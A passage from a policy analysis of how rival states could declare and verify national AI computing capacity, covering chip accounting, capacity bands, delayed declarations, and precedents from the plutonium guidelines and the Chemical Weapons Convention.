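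Declaring only a national total eases the leader's fears about targeting, spying and commercial secrets, because those fears concern individual sites. It does not ease the fear of spurring the follower to build faster, since a single ratio between the two totals is easier to quote in a budget debate than a list of 120 buildings. The follower gains less, because a total hides its smuggled chips but still shows that it has less capacity than the leader.

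Totals can also include chips that neither government would put on a site list. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states may have many AI chips in sensitive military data centers and refuse to let others track them. A government could add those chips to its total without saying where they are, but inspectors who cannot enter the sites would have trouble confirming the number.

### Checking a total by accounting

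Inspectors could check a total without a site list in much the same way that an auditor checks a company's inventory:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retired chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published proposals and found that six would track chip production. Those six would use the production records to make sure that new chips reach monitored buildings. Using the records to confirm a national total is an extrapolation from these proposals.

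Suppose the leader's analysts try to reconstruct the follower's account for one year. The figures below are invented.

| Term | Thousands of H100-equivalents | Likely error, plus or minus |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,500 | 150 |
| Domestic production | + 400 | 40 |
| Recorded imports | + 200 | 4 |
| Smuggled imports | + 100 | 50 |
| Exports | − 20 | 1 |
| Retired chips | − 80 | 40 |
| Closing stock | 2,100 | 168 |

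If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 168,000, or 8 percent of the closing stock. If every error went in the same direction, the estimate would be off by 285,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the opening stock. If inspectors could establish that figure exactly, the combined error would fall to about 76,000.

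### Chips already sold

The opening stock is hard to establish because companies bought millions of AI chips before anyone planned to account for them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that about 3.4 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents belong to smaller companies and unknown owners outside China. They think hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Barnett concludes that newly made chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold.

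An initial error matters less as capacity grows. If the follower's capacity rises by 50 percent a year, an initial error of 150,000 falls from 10 percent of the total to 3 percent after three years. But if the two states agree to halt growth, which is when accurate accounts matter most, the error stays at 10 percent until the old chips wear out.

### New production

Several companies help make an AI chip, and each keeps its own records. A designer such as Nvidia orders the processors from a chip factory, or fab, usually one owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Another plant then joins each processor to stacks of fast memory, a step called advanced packaging, which TSMC also dominates. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory.

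Inspectors could compare these records. An H100 has five working memory stacks, so 100,000 H100s need 500,000 stacks, plus some spares. If memory makers had delivered 650,000 stacks for these chips, the designer would have to account for the other 150,000, which is enough for another 30,000 chips.

Counting silicon wafers, the disks on which fabs make chips, is less precise. One wafer has room for about 60 processors as large as the one in an H100, but fabs keep secret what share of them work. A wafer yields 36 working chips if the share is 60 percent and 48 if it is 80 percent.

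Most of these companies are in the United States or in places friendly to it, so American officials could probably get their records more easily than Chinese officials could. To check the American total, Chinese officials would have to trust records from their rival's suppliers or send inspectors to the factories.

Foreign sales records could confirm at most about a quarter of the computing capacity inside China, because legal imports provide only that share by ChinaTalk's estimates. To check the chips made in China, the United States would need records from Huawei and its suppliers, and the Chinese government could alter those records.

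Sales records for chipmaking machines would help a little in checking a national total. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and export controls keep them out of China. Chinese fabs use older machines, and the number they have limits how many chips they can make. But the fabs can also use those machines to make phone processors, so the number of machines sets only a loose limit on AI chip output.

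A fab's records can also misidentify who received its chips, even if they count the chips correctly. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, which US rules barred from supplying Huawei. Another company had apparently placed the order.

### Imports, exports and retired chips

For legal trade, inspectors can compare the seller's records with the buyer's. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may not appear in supply-chain or financial records at all, but they may still leave a gap in the accounts of the country they were smuggled from. If companies in Malaysia bought 100,000 chips and can account for only 70,000, the other 30,000 have probably gone abroad, though the accounts would not show which country has them. An exchange between only the United States and China would not reveal this gap, because Malaysia would have to keep accounts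 too.

The follower's government also has to decide whether to count the smuggled chips it knows of. Its total would be false if it left them out, and would exceed what legal trade and domestic production can explain if it included them. It could avoid both problems by reporting the chips as domestic production, for which only Chinese companies have records.

China's account could also balance even if it left out the chips its companies rent abroad, which make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate.

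Retired chips are easy to misreport. If the leader said it scrapped 5 percent of its chips in a year, or 600,000 H100-equivalents, but moved 240,000 of them to a secret site, the account would still balance. To prevent this, inspectors could watch the chips being destroyed, or the agreement could assume a fixed lifetime for every chip. A fixed lifetime would be wrong for many chips but would leave governments less room to cheat.

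### Tracking chips instead of searching for sites

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centers, partly because small sites are easy to hide. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a government that had the chips could probably hide a cluster that size. Twenty such clusters could together train a model that would otherwise need a site with 100,000 chips. Even if splitting up the work cost 30 percent more, a government determined to cheat could afford it.

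Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that computing power per watt rises by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, 6 megawatts would support more than six times as much computing after four years.

Inspectors looking for data centers would also visit many buildings without AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that non-AI work used more than 80 percent of data center electricity. In contrast, fewer than 20 fabs make the most advanced AI chips.

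Their case for tracking chips supports accounting, but they want to track the chips to the buildings that house them. In the version that governments could use soonest, owners would register where their chips are, and inspectors and cameras would check that the chips stay there. This amounts to a site list. Declaring only a total gives up that check, because the records show that chips entered the country but not that they are still there.

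Future chips might make it possible to verify which country they are in without revealing an address. Each chip would hold a secret key and use it to sign replies to messages from servers in known places. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so if a signed reply arrives within two milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. Replies to several servers would narrow down the area. Scher and Thiergart note that this method might reveal only a chip's general location.

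The number of chips that replied would be only a minimum for the national total, because a government could switch off other chips or disconnect them from the network. Someone who extracted a chip's key could also make another computer reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart think that existing chips are probably not secure enough to resist a major state, and that more secure ones would take at least two years to develop.

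An alternative is to attach a security processor to each existing chip and seal both in a tamper-proof case. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing this device would take one to two years, and that producing and fitting it would take about another year. Technicians would need access to every chip, so they would first have to know where the chips were.

People who work with the chips or the accounts might also reveal that a total is false. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews relatively simple to set up, but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the deception and how loyal those people are. Falsifying a total might involve only the few officials who add up the companies' figures, which is fewer people than the builders, engineers and guards needed for a secret data center.

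### What a small error can hide

A 5 percent error in the national total is 75,000 H100-equivalents for the follower and 600,000 for the leader. The follower could hide two or three of its average sites in that margin, and the leader could hide six of its much larger ones. To limit the leader to 75,000 hidden units as well, inspectors would have to know its total to within about 0.6 percent, and public estimates are far less accurate than that.

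An agreement could set the permitted error as a number of H100-equivalents instead of a percentage. That would treat the two states equally on paper, but the state with more capacity would have to keep much more accurate accounts.

How much the error matters depends on what the two states have promised. Under a cap of 15 million units, 600,000 units are 4 percent of the limit. Under a halt on training, those 600,000 units could perform nearly 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days at 40 percent of their rated speed. Even the follower's 75,000 units could perform more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations over the same period, enough for a very large training run.

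Errors may also be deliberate. A government that knew its rival's analysts could be off by 5 percent might understate its total by 4 percent every year, and no single year's figure would look wrong. After five straight years of declared totals below their estimates, the analysts would have reason to suspect more than chance, although they might have assumed the wrong lifetime for old chips.

Even an exact total does not show how the chips are connected, so it proves compliance with a limit on cluster size only if it is below that limit. Suppose the limit is 200,000 H100-equivalents per cluster and a smaller country declares a total of 150,000. It could not build a forbidden cluster on its own territory even if it connected every chip it owned and had 30 percent more than it declared. Smaller countries might therefore need to declare only totals, while the two largest powers declared much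 more.

### Working out what the total leaves out

A total reveals more when a rival already knows part of it. Suppose the leader has learned from satellite images and news reports that three of the follower's sites hold 900,000 of its 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The leader can then work out that the other 47 sites hold 600,000, or about 13,000 each on average. If its estimate for the three large sites is off by up to 15 percent in either direction, the remainder could be anywhere from 465,000 to 735,000.

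Subtraction can also reveal a false declaration. If the leader's analysts found sites that together clearly held 1.8 million units, they would know that the follower's declaration of 1.5 million was false, even if they had not found every site.

A rival could learn still more by comparing successive totals. Huawei's campus at Horinger could hold about 81,000 H100-equivalents with Huawei chips or 200,000 with more efficient ones. Suppose a campus like it were the only large site to open between two declarations. The rival would conclude that the campus had Huawei chips if the national total rose by about 80,000, and would suspect imported chips if it rose by 200,000. Smaller sites that opened or closed at the same time would make this inference less certain.

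Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish figures for an industry with few companies. If only two companies make cement in a region, each can subtract its own output from the published total and learn the other's. Many offices therefore use dominance rules to decide which totals to withhold.

Under an (n, k) rule, an office withholds a total if the n largest contributors account for more than k percent of it. If n is 3 and k is 75, the office could publish the follower's total, because its three largest sites account for only 60 percent.

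A p-percent rule tests for subtraction directly. The office withholds a total if

total − largest contribution − second-largest contribution < p percent of the largest contribution.

Suppose one company owns 1.2 million of the follower's 1.5 million units, a second owns 250,000 and the rest own 50,000. The second company can subtract its own units from the total and conclude that the largest has at most 1.25 million, which is only about 4 percent too high. With p at 10, the office would withhold the total, because the 50,000 units owned by the rest are less than 10 percent of the largest company's 1.2 million.

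Dominance rules usually assume that each reader knows only its own contribution. A rival government with satellites knows something about most large sites, so a declaration would need a stricter test that treats all of those sites as known. If the follower declared 1.5 million units and the leader already knew the size of sites holding 1.45 million, the leader could subtract to find the remaining 50,000, which might be one secret cluster.

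A statistical office can respond by withholding the figure or merging it with others, but a government that has agreed to declare its total cannot withhold it. If it declared a joint figure with its allies, its rival would not know how much each country had. Rounding is more practical, though it helps only if the rounding step is large compared with a site's capacity.

### The plutonium guidelines

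Governments have published national totals of a sensitive material before. In December 1992, the IAEA began hosting talks among the countries with the largest civilian stocks of plutonium, which can fuel reactors or bombs. Nine countries agreed on guidelines in 1997: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Belgium, Germany, Japan and Switzerland. The IAEA published the guidelines in 1998 as INFCIRC/549, *Communication Received from Certain Member States*.

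Under the guidelines, each government publishes its plutonium holdings as of 31 December each year. It gives four national totals for plutonium that has not yet been in a reactor: the amounts in storage at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel; at plants that are making it into fuel; in finished fuel; and elsewhere. The form does not require site names.

Governments round these figures to the nearest 100 kilograms and report any amount under 50 kilograms simply as "under 50 kilograms". They also estimate the plutonium in used fuel to the nearest 1,000 kilograms. China did not promise the used-fuel estimate in its 1997 letter, so its commitment was narrower from the start.

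Rounding to 100 kilograms makes little difference to a stock of many tonnes, but 100 kilograms is a large amount in military terms. *Analyzing China's Plutonium Holdings* (Kobayashi 2025) estimates that one warhead takes about 3.5 kilograms. At that rate, 100 kilograms would be enough for 28 warheads, although most civilian plutonium is less suitable for weapons.

The form has separate lines for foreign-owned plutonium and for plutonium that a country keeps abroad. Japan, for example, owned 44.4 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2024, but only 8.6 tonnes were in Japan, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

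Two governments' declarations can also be compared. France reported holding 14.45 tonnes of foreign plutonium at the end of 2023, almost all of it Japanese, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* (2025). A computing declaration could similarly list chips that foreign companies own or rent separately.

Japan's figures are also available in more detail than the guidelines require. *State of Separated Plutonium* (2025), by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, breaks down the stock by operator and lists some reactors by name.

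The guidelines require each government to keep detailed accounts, with regular physical inventories and checks of the records, but they do not provide for anyone else to check the published totals. The IAEA circulates the declarations, and its inspectors see some of the material for other reasons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reports that governments declared roughly 379 tonnes of plutonium for the end of 2024, of which only about 146 tonnes were under inspection by the IAEA or Euratom, the European nuclear agency. Other countries therefore have to rely on the owner's figures for most of the plutonium.

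Some plutonium declarations were incomplete even though nobody seemed to be cheating. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium (INFCIRC/549)* (2004, updated 2010) found that Germany did not report how much of its separated plutonium was abroad, mainly because it lacked central accounting. The US government would have the same difficulty declaring AI chips, since it does not collect the figures.

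The institute also found that since 2006 Japan had reported only the fissile portion of its plutonium held abroad, the portion that can sustain a chain reaction. This made its figures hard to compare with earlier ones. A change of number format would cause a similar problem in a computing declaration.

### Why China stopped reporting

China reported no separated civilian plutonium in its declarations for the years up to 2007. It sent its last report on 18 September 2017 (IAEA, *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium*, 2017), declaring 40.9 kilograms for the end of 2016. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks nuclear arsenals, dates the end of China's reporting to 2016, the last year covered.

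Kobayashi writes that China gave no specific reason for ending its reports to the IAEA, and that it is the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers to have stopped. The United States and Britain have also missed deadlines. Neither had sent its 2023 report by early March 2025, although Britain had published its figures at home.

Judging by the timing, the Chinese government may have stopped declaring its stock to conceal the stock's growth, but there is no direct evidence of its motive. China made declarations while it had almost no stock and stopped as it was preparing to produce much more. It began building a large reprocessing plant after 2015, and Kobayashi estimates that a smaller pilot plant began full operation around 2019.

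The missing reports have encouraged suspicion. Kobayashi noticed that outside experts' estimate of China's military plutonium stayed at 2.9 tonnes from 2022 to 2024, while China's estimated arsenal grew from 350 to 500 warheads. The new warheads should have used 450 to 600 kilograms of plutonium. China might have replaced it from civilian sources, he suggests, but the estimates might also be out of date or imprecise. The plutonium estimate has a margin of error of 0.6 tonnes, enough to account for all 150 new warheads.

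He also sees strong reasons for China not to divert civilian plutonium. China's fast reactors use Russian fuel and its heavy-water reactors came from Canada, and it has promised to use imported nuclear material and equipment only for peaceful purposes. Annual declarations would not have proved that China wasn't diverting plutonium, since nobody would have verified them, but a sudden unexplained fall in the declared civilian stock would have been a warning.

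China's published totals for AI computing are just as voluntary, and China could stop issuing them without breaking any agreement. A treaty could set a deadline for each total and treat a missed deadline as a violation. The other government would then be entitled to respond without first proving that anything was hidden.

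## Capacity bands in place of exact figures

A capacity band hides much more of a national total than rounding does. A government can declare a band for the whole country or for each site.

Bands of equal width work badly when countries differ greatly in capacity. Suppose every band is 5 million H100-equivalents wide. The leader, with 12 million, declares 10 to 15 million, so its rival knows its capacity to within a factor of 1.5. The follower, with 1.5 million, declares 0 to 5 million, the same band it would declare if it had almost no chips. If each edge is instead a constant multiple of the one before, every country's capacity is uncertain by about the same proportion. Edges at 1, 3, 10 and 30 million come close, since each is about three times the previous one.

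### What two bands reveal about the gap

With these edges, the leader declares 10 to 30 million and the follower 1 to 3 million. The leader's advantage could be as small as 3.3 to one (10 million against 3 million) or as large as 30 to one (30 million against 1 million). The true ratio is eight to one, but an observer knows only that it falls in this range.

In general, suppose each band spans a factor b. If the leader's band starts at L and the follower's at F, then

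lowest ratio = L ÷ (b × F)

highest ratio = (b × L) ÷ F

highest ratio ÷ lowest ratio = b².

Here b is 3, so the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 9. If the leader declared an exact figure of 12 million and only the follower used a band, the ratio would lie between 4 and 12, so it would be uncertain by a factor of 3.

Public estimates of the real American lead over China range from about five to one to thirteen to one, so the highest is only 2.6 times the lowest. Two governments that exchanged bands this wide would learn little about the gap. The exchange would narrow the range of estimates only if the top of each band were less than 1.6 times the bottom.

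A wide band can still narrow an existing estimate if one of its edges falls inside the estimate's range. ChinaTalk's estimate for China has a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If China counted the same chips and declared 1 to 3 million, analysts could rule out everything above 3 million.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of careless racing, disclosure does most harm when rivals are close and helps when they are far apart. Bands may also suit this pattern. Two states in the same band cannot tell from their declarations which of them is ahead, but if there is an empty band between them, both know that one has at least three times as much as the other. The states would also have agreed in advance how much to disclose as the gap narrowed, so neither would have to stop declaring at a tense moment. Declarations in neighboring bands are harder to interpret because they allow any ratio up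 to ten to one, even when the states are practically equal, as with 9.9 million and 10.1 million.

A band can also alarm a rival more than an exact figure would. A follower that planned for the worst plausible case, as Robert McNamara said he had done, would assume the leader had 30 million H100-equivalents, two and a half times the true figure.

### Bands for each site

Site bands conceal less about a country's total capacity than they seem to, because the bands can be added up. Suppose the follower declares ten sites with 30,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents each and forty with 10,000 to 30,000 each. The lower limits add up to 700,000 for the country and the upper limits to 2.2 million.

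But the sites are unlikely to all be at the bottom of their bands, or all at the top. If each site is equally likely to be anywhere in its band, the best estimate is 1.45 million, and the true total is probably within about 10 percent of that. A rival would learn far more from these 50 bands than from one national band of 1 to 3 million. So a government that wanted to keep its total vague would have to withhold its site bands from the rival too.

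The estimate assumes that nobody is trying to defeat it. The follower could fill every site to just below its upper edge and have almost 2.2 million units, and all 50 declarations would still be true.

### Growth inside a band

The follower could nearly double its capacity, from 1.5 million to just under 3 million units, without changing its national declaration. The leader could likewise grow from 12 million to just under 30 million, adding almost 18 million units, or about twelve times the follower's starting capacity. At 50 percent growth a year, this would take the leader a little over two years.

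A band also makes it harder to prove that the follower's declaration is false. If the follower declares sites with 1.5 million units and hides another with 300,000, its real total is 1.8 million. An exact declaration of 1.5 million would then be false, but a band of 1 to 3 million would still be true. To disprove the band, the leader's analysts would have to find enough hidden sites to bring the total above 3 million.

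Narrower bands leave less room for both kinds of growth, open and secret.

| Factor each band spans | Factor by which the ratio is uncertain | Most growth a band can hide | Time to cross a band at 50 percent growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 20 percent | 5 months |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 50 percent | 1 year |
| 2 | 4 | 100 percent | 1.7 years |
| 3 | 9 | 200 percent | 2.7 years |
| 10 | 100 | 900 percent | 5.7 years |

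If each band's upper limit were 1.2 times its lower limit, a fast-growing country would change bands at almost every annual declaration, and its rival would learn nearly as much as from exact totals.

### Edges at the limit and reports of crossings

If the two states have agreed on a cap, one band edge should be at the cap. Under a cap of 15 million units, a declaration of 10 to 30 million would not show whether the leader was complying, because 12 million would be legal and 25 million would not. With an edge at 15 million, the leader could show compliance by declaring 10 to 15 million.

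Both states could even declare just "under 15 million", which would reveal nothing about the gap between them. But neither would get any warning before the other reached the cap. Adding a band boundary at 13 million would give about four months' warning if capacity grew by 50 percent a year.

A band is easy to check when the true figure is far from the edges. An account of the follower's chips with an 8 percent error would still confirm that 1.5 million lies between 1 and 3 million. Inspectors need as much accuracy near an edge as they would for an exact total. If the leader had 14.8 million units, a 1.4 percent error could put it on the wrong side of the cap. Cryptographic methods might let a state prove that its figure lies in a band without revealing the figure, but the figure would still have to be right.

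Bands do not suit a halt on growth, because the limit would be each state's present capacity. The upper edges would have to be at 12 million for the leader and 1.5 million for the follower, which is the same as declaring exact totals.

The two states could also agree to report immediately when they crossed the edge of a band. Neither could then grow far into the next band before its rival found out, but each report would in effect give an exact total for that day. If the follower reported passing 1 million units and then, two years later, 3 million, the leader could calculate that the follower's capacity had grown by 73 percent a year and would reach 10 million in a little over two more years at that pace. Analysts could also add up the capacity of the sites they had found by the day of the second crossing and see how far their total fell short of 3 million.

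If the follower reported the crossing only in its next annual declaration, the leader would find out up to a year late and know less precisely how many units the follower had. At 73 percent growth, the follower might by then have anything from 3 million to 5.2 million.

A small increase in capacity can look large when it moves a state into a higher band. If the follower grows from 2.99 million to 3.01 million, it moves from the 1–3 million band to the 3–10 million band. If the leader is still in the 10–30 million band, the possible ratio of the leader's capacity to the follower's changes from between 3.3 and 30 to between 1 and 10. Officials in the leading state could no longer rule out that the follower had caught up, even though its capacity had grown by less than 1 percent.

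### Ranges in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical companies have declared their output in ranges for decades under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collects the declarations and inspects the plants. The treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, have few if any peaceful uses. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, including phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

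Part VIII of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the ranges for Schedule 3 chemicals. Part IX gives wider ranges for plants that make other organic chemicals. Governments declare these plants because their owners could adapt some of them to make weapons.

| Output | Ranges, in tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Each Schedule 3 chemical at a site | 30 to 200; 200 to 1,000; 1,000 to 10,000; 10,000 to 100,000; above 100,000 |
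| Other organic chemicals at a site | Under 1,000; 1,000 to 10,000; above 10,000 |
| Organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, for each plant | Under 200; 200 to 1,000; 1,000 to 10,000; above 10,000 |

Most of these ranges span a factor of 5 to 10, so they are much wider than the bands in the computing example. A site could raise its phosgene output ninefold, from 1,100 to 9,900 tonnes, and stay in the same range.

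National figures are far more precise. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), each government declares how much of every Schedule 3 chemical its country produced, imported and exported in the previous year, to three significant figures. A country that made 123,456 tonnes would declare 123,000. If all of it came from one site, anyone who saw the total would know that site's output almost exactly, even if the site had declared only a range.

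Plants that handle the more dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals must declare amounts, not ranges. They must also report any increase over the amount they planned for the year, while a Schedule 3 plant must report an increase only if it moves the plant into a higher range or past the threshold for inspection. A computing agreement could similarly require exact figures for the largest clusters and ranges for ordinary sites.

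Governments must report a planned move into a higher Schedule 3 range at least five days in advance. US federal regulations require American companies to tell the Commerce Department at least 15 days ahead (eCFR, *Advance declaration requirements for additionally planned production of Schedule 3 chemicals*).

Countries that use the same ranges do not all count the same things. The OPCW exempts mixtures that contain 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical. American companies leave out mixtures with less than 80 percent, according to eCFR's *Annual declaration requirements for plant sites that produce a Schedule 3 chemical*. Bands for computing capacity would need an agreed unit, just as exact totals would.

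### Who sees the declarations

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits the organization to collecting the minimum information it needs, and staff may see confidential information only if their work requires it. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before the OPCW clears an employee to see confidential information about its country. The OPCW is not liable if confidential information leaks.

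The government that supplies information decides how secret it is. The OPCW (2008) uses three levels, restricted, protected and highly protected, and tells governments to consider both how a disclosure could harm one company and how it could help another. The OPCW cannot publish even unclassified information without the consent of the government that supplied it.

Other member states can ask the OPCW for a list of declared Schedule 3 sites, which gives each site's name, owner, address and chemicals but not its production ranges. Governments thus treat a plant's output as more sensitive than its location, whereas the leading AI power might be at least as worried about revealing the locations of its computing sites as their capacity.

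### How inspectors check a range

The OPCW inspects Schedule 3 sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year, which is where the second range begins. It picks sites at random, weighted by region and by what it knows of each site. The host country gets five days' notice, and an inspection lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Each year, a country receives at most three inspections plus 5 percent of the sites it has declared, up to a total of 20. Under the same formula, the leader's 120 computing sites would get at most nine inspections a year and the follower's 50 would get at most five.

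The inspectors check that a site's activities match its declaration, and above all that it contains no Schedule 1 chemicals. They can examine pipes, tanks and control equipment, and take samples to look for undeclared chemicals. They see records only if they and the host agree that the records would help. They should be able to tell from the equipment whether a plant makes hundreds of tonnes or tens of thousands, but they could hardly measure a year's output in one day.

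Inspectors can check a range more easily than an exact chip count. Suppose a site declares 10,000 to 30,000 H100s. At 32 chips per rack, that is about 310 to 940 racks. Inspectors who counted 600 full racks could confirm the range without reading most of the serial numbers. They would also learn that the site had about 19,000 chips, so declaring a range would keep that figure from others only if the inspectors didn't disclose it.

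Capacity bands would also hide a diversion. If the site had 28,000 chips and the follower moved 10,000 of them to a secret site, the remaining 18,000 would still be in the declared range. If the follower had declared an exact figure, it would have to bring in replacements from another site to match it.

### How well the ranges have worked

The OPCW has published some of its experience with these declarations, though it is describing its own work. The OPCW (2025) reports that 39 of the 41 governments that expected to have activities to declare for 2025 submitted at least part of their declaration on time.

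Reports of changes during the year have been less reliable. Many arrive late, including those of moves into a higher range, and the OPCW often learns of the change only from the next annual declaration or during an inspection. A duty to report when computing capacity moves into a new band might have the same weakness, although two wary rivals would watch each other's deadlines more closely.

Declarations for other chemical plants contain so little detail that the OPCW often cannot tell whether a plant belongs on the list. Some companies declared sites that the treaty does not cover because they only mix purchased chemicals, and inspectors usually discovered this only after they arrived. Such mistakes caused a large share of unnecessary inspections, and outdated entries caused others until most governments began replacing their whole list every year.

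A plant's output is also a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Urea, for example, is mainly a fertilizer, and factories make it in enormous quantities. According to SIPRI, the OPCW changed how it selects plants so that fewer inspections would go to urea plants.

None of these problems comes from the width of the ranges, but that does not show that wide ranges would hold up against a government that wanted to exploit them. Inspectors are looking for weapons, and the treaty does not limit how much phosgene a country may make for industry, so a plant can make 2,000 or 9,000 tonnes without breaking any rule. Under a cap on computing capacity, a state's compliance would depend on the amount it had.

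### What a computing agreement could borrow

The chemical ranges exist largely to protect companies from competitors, who could use exact output figures to work out a plant's costs and market share. AI companies have a similar reason to hide their capacity at each site. The ranges were not designed to hide one country's strength from another, which the precise national totals would reveal anyway.

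Each range also applies to a plant listed by name and address, so inspectors know where to go. A government that declared only a national band for computing would give inspectors no site to visit and no exact total to compare with production and trade records. The chemical precedent is therefore not evidence that bands work without a site list.

A computing agreement modeled on the treaty would combine an exact national total, a list of named sites and a range for each site. The total would force the follower to reveal how far behind it was. The leader would have to disclose where its sites were, but it could hide which one mattered most if the top range had no upper limit. If it declared ten sites as "above 100,000", the one with 3 million units would look the same on paper as the other nine. Satellite images of its cooling equipment would probably still identify it.

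## Declarations released after a delay

A delayed declaration can give exact totals or even a full site list, because it hides only what has changed since the date of its figures. For AI computing, that may be most of a country's capacity. If capacity multiplies by g every year, figures that are d years old show

share of present capacity = 1 ÷ gᵈ.

The earlier examples assumed that the leader's capacity grew by 50 percent a year (g = 1.5). Most estimates of real growth are higher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 AI clusters, and Epoch AI reports that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, though that rate is for the largest clusters rather than national stocks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. China's official total grew about 2.5-fold (146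 percent) in the year to September 2026, according to WAM's *China’s digital industry revenue rises 14.8%* (2026).

Growth in China's capacity may already be slowing. The total rose from 1,882 EFLOPS in March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), to 2,592 in September. At that pace, capacity would multiply by only 1.9 in a year, close to the 88 percent growth that the research firm IDC and the Chinese company Inspur projected for 2026, as Global Times reported.

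| Growth a year | Where the rate comes from | Shown after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | The leader in earlier examples | 82 percent | 67 percent | 44 percent |
| 1.9-fold | China, March to September 2026 | 73 percent | 53 percent | 28 percent |
| 2.5-fold | Leading clusters, 2019 to 2025; China, year to September 2026 | 63 percent | 40 percent | 16 percent |
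| 3-fold | World stock, 2025 | 58 percent | 33 percent | 11 percent |

At 2.5-fold growth, a leader with 12 million H100-equivalents today would publish a year-old figure of 4.8 million.

The same delay hides more of the largest site's capacity. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the largest site on a year-old list would have about 30 percent of the capacity of today's largest. A different site might also be the largest by the time the list is released, because several campuses have held the record in turn.

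A delay also hides more of what new chips can do than a count in H100-equivalents would show. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold. Year-old figures would therefore reflect 38 percent of current computing capacity but only 22 percent of current capacity to run agents.

An agreement would also have to say whether a chip counts when it is delivered or when it starts running. Companies had bought roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. A three-month-old count of delivered chips can therefore be close to the number running today.

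### Filling in the missing months

A rival's analysts would not take an old figure as the present one. They would project it forward, so what the delay really hides from them is any change in the rate of growth. If they think growth lies somewhere between a low and a high rate, their range for present capacity spans a factor of

(high growth ÷ low growth)ᵈ.

With capacity growing between 1.9-fold and 3-fold a year, a one-year delay leaves present capacity uncertain by a factor of 1.6, about as much as a narrow capacity band does. The factor is 1.3 for a six-month delay and 2.5 for a two-year delay.

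China's totals show how such a projection can fail. If the ministry had released them six months late, analysts at the end of September 2026 would have had only the totals up to March 2026. Those rose from about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025 to 1,882 in March, an increase of 79 percent. If analysts had expected the same percentage increase over the next six months, they would have estimated about 3,360 EFLOPS for September 2026, which is 30 percent above the actual total of 2,592. If growth had sped up, their estimate would have been too low.

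### Old totals and the present gap

A delay may hide much of both totals and still reveal the gap between them. If two countries grow at the same rate, the old ratio equals the present one, however old the figures are. Otherwise,

ratio in the old figures = present ratio × (follower's growth ÷ leader's growth)ᵈ.

Suppose the leader's capacity has grown 2.5-fold over the past year and the follower's fourfold. A year ago the leader had 4.8 million units and the follower had 375,000. Year-old declarations would therefore show a lead of 12.8 to 1, when the current lead is 8 to 1.

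At first this error helps the follower, because officials in the leading state see less reason to tighten export controls. It also makes the follower look weaker to third countries. The leader's officials may be alarmed a year later, when the declared ratio drops from 12.8 to 8. If the growth rates haven't changed, the true ratio will be 5 by then, and anyone planning for the worst will assume a ratio close to that.

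If instead the leader's capacity had grown fourfold and the follower's 2.5-fold, the old figures would show a ratio of 5 to 1. The follower might then think it was close enough to win by cutting back on safety.

The past few years look more like this case. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts China's share of performance at about 40 percent at the start of 2022, so the United States led by at most 1.5 to one. By March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent and China 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. A three-year-old ratio would have been badly wrong by then, although according to the study, the high Chinese share in 2022 may only reflect gaps in its data. Epoch AI also found that Chinese companies' share of world capacity had been falling up to the end of 2025.

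More recent growth rates are similar. If American capacity grew 2.6-fold, as world capacity did, and Chinese capacity grew by the official 146 percent (2.46-fold), a year-old ratio of the two would be off by only about 6 percent.

Officials could also misjudge the gap by comparing their own current capacity with their rival's old figure. In the example with the fast-growing follower, the leader would compare its current 12 million with the follower's old figure of 375,000 and see a lead of 32 to one. The follower would compare its current 1.5 million with the leader's old figure of 4.8 million and think the leader was only 3.2 times as large. Declarations would have to show both countries' figures for the same date to prevent this.

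### How quickly a state could break an agreement

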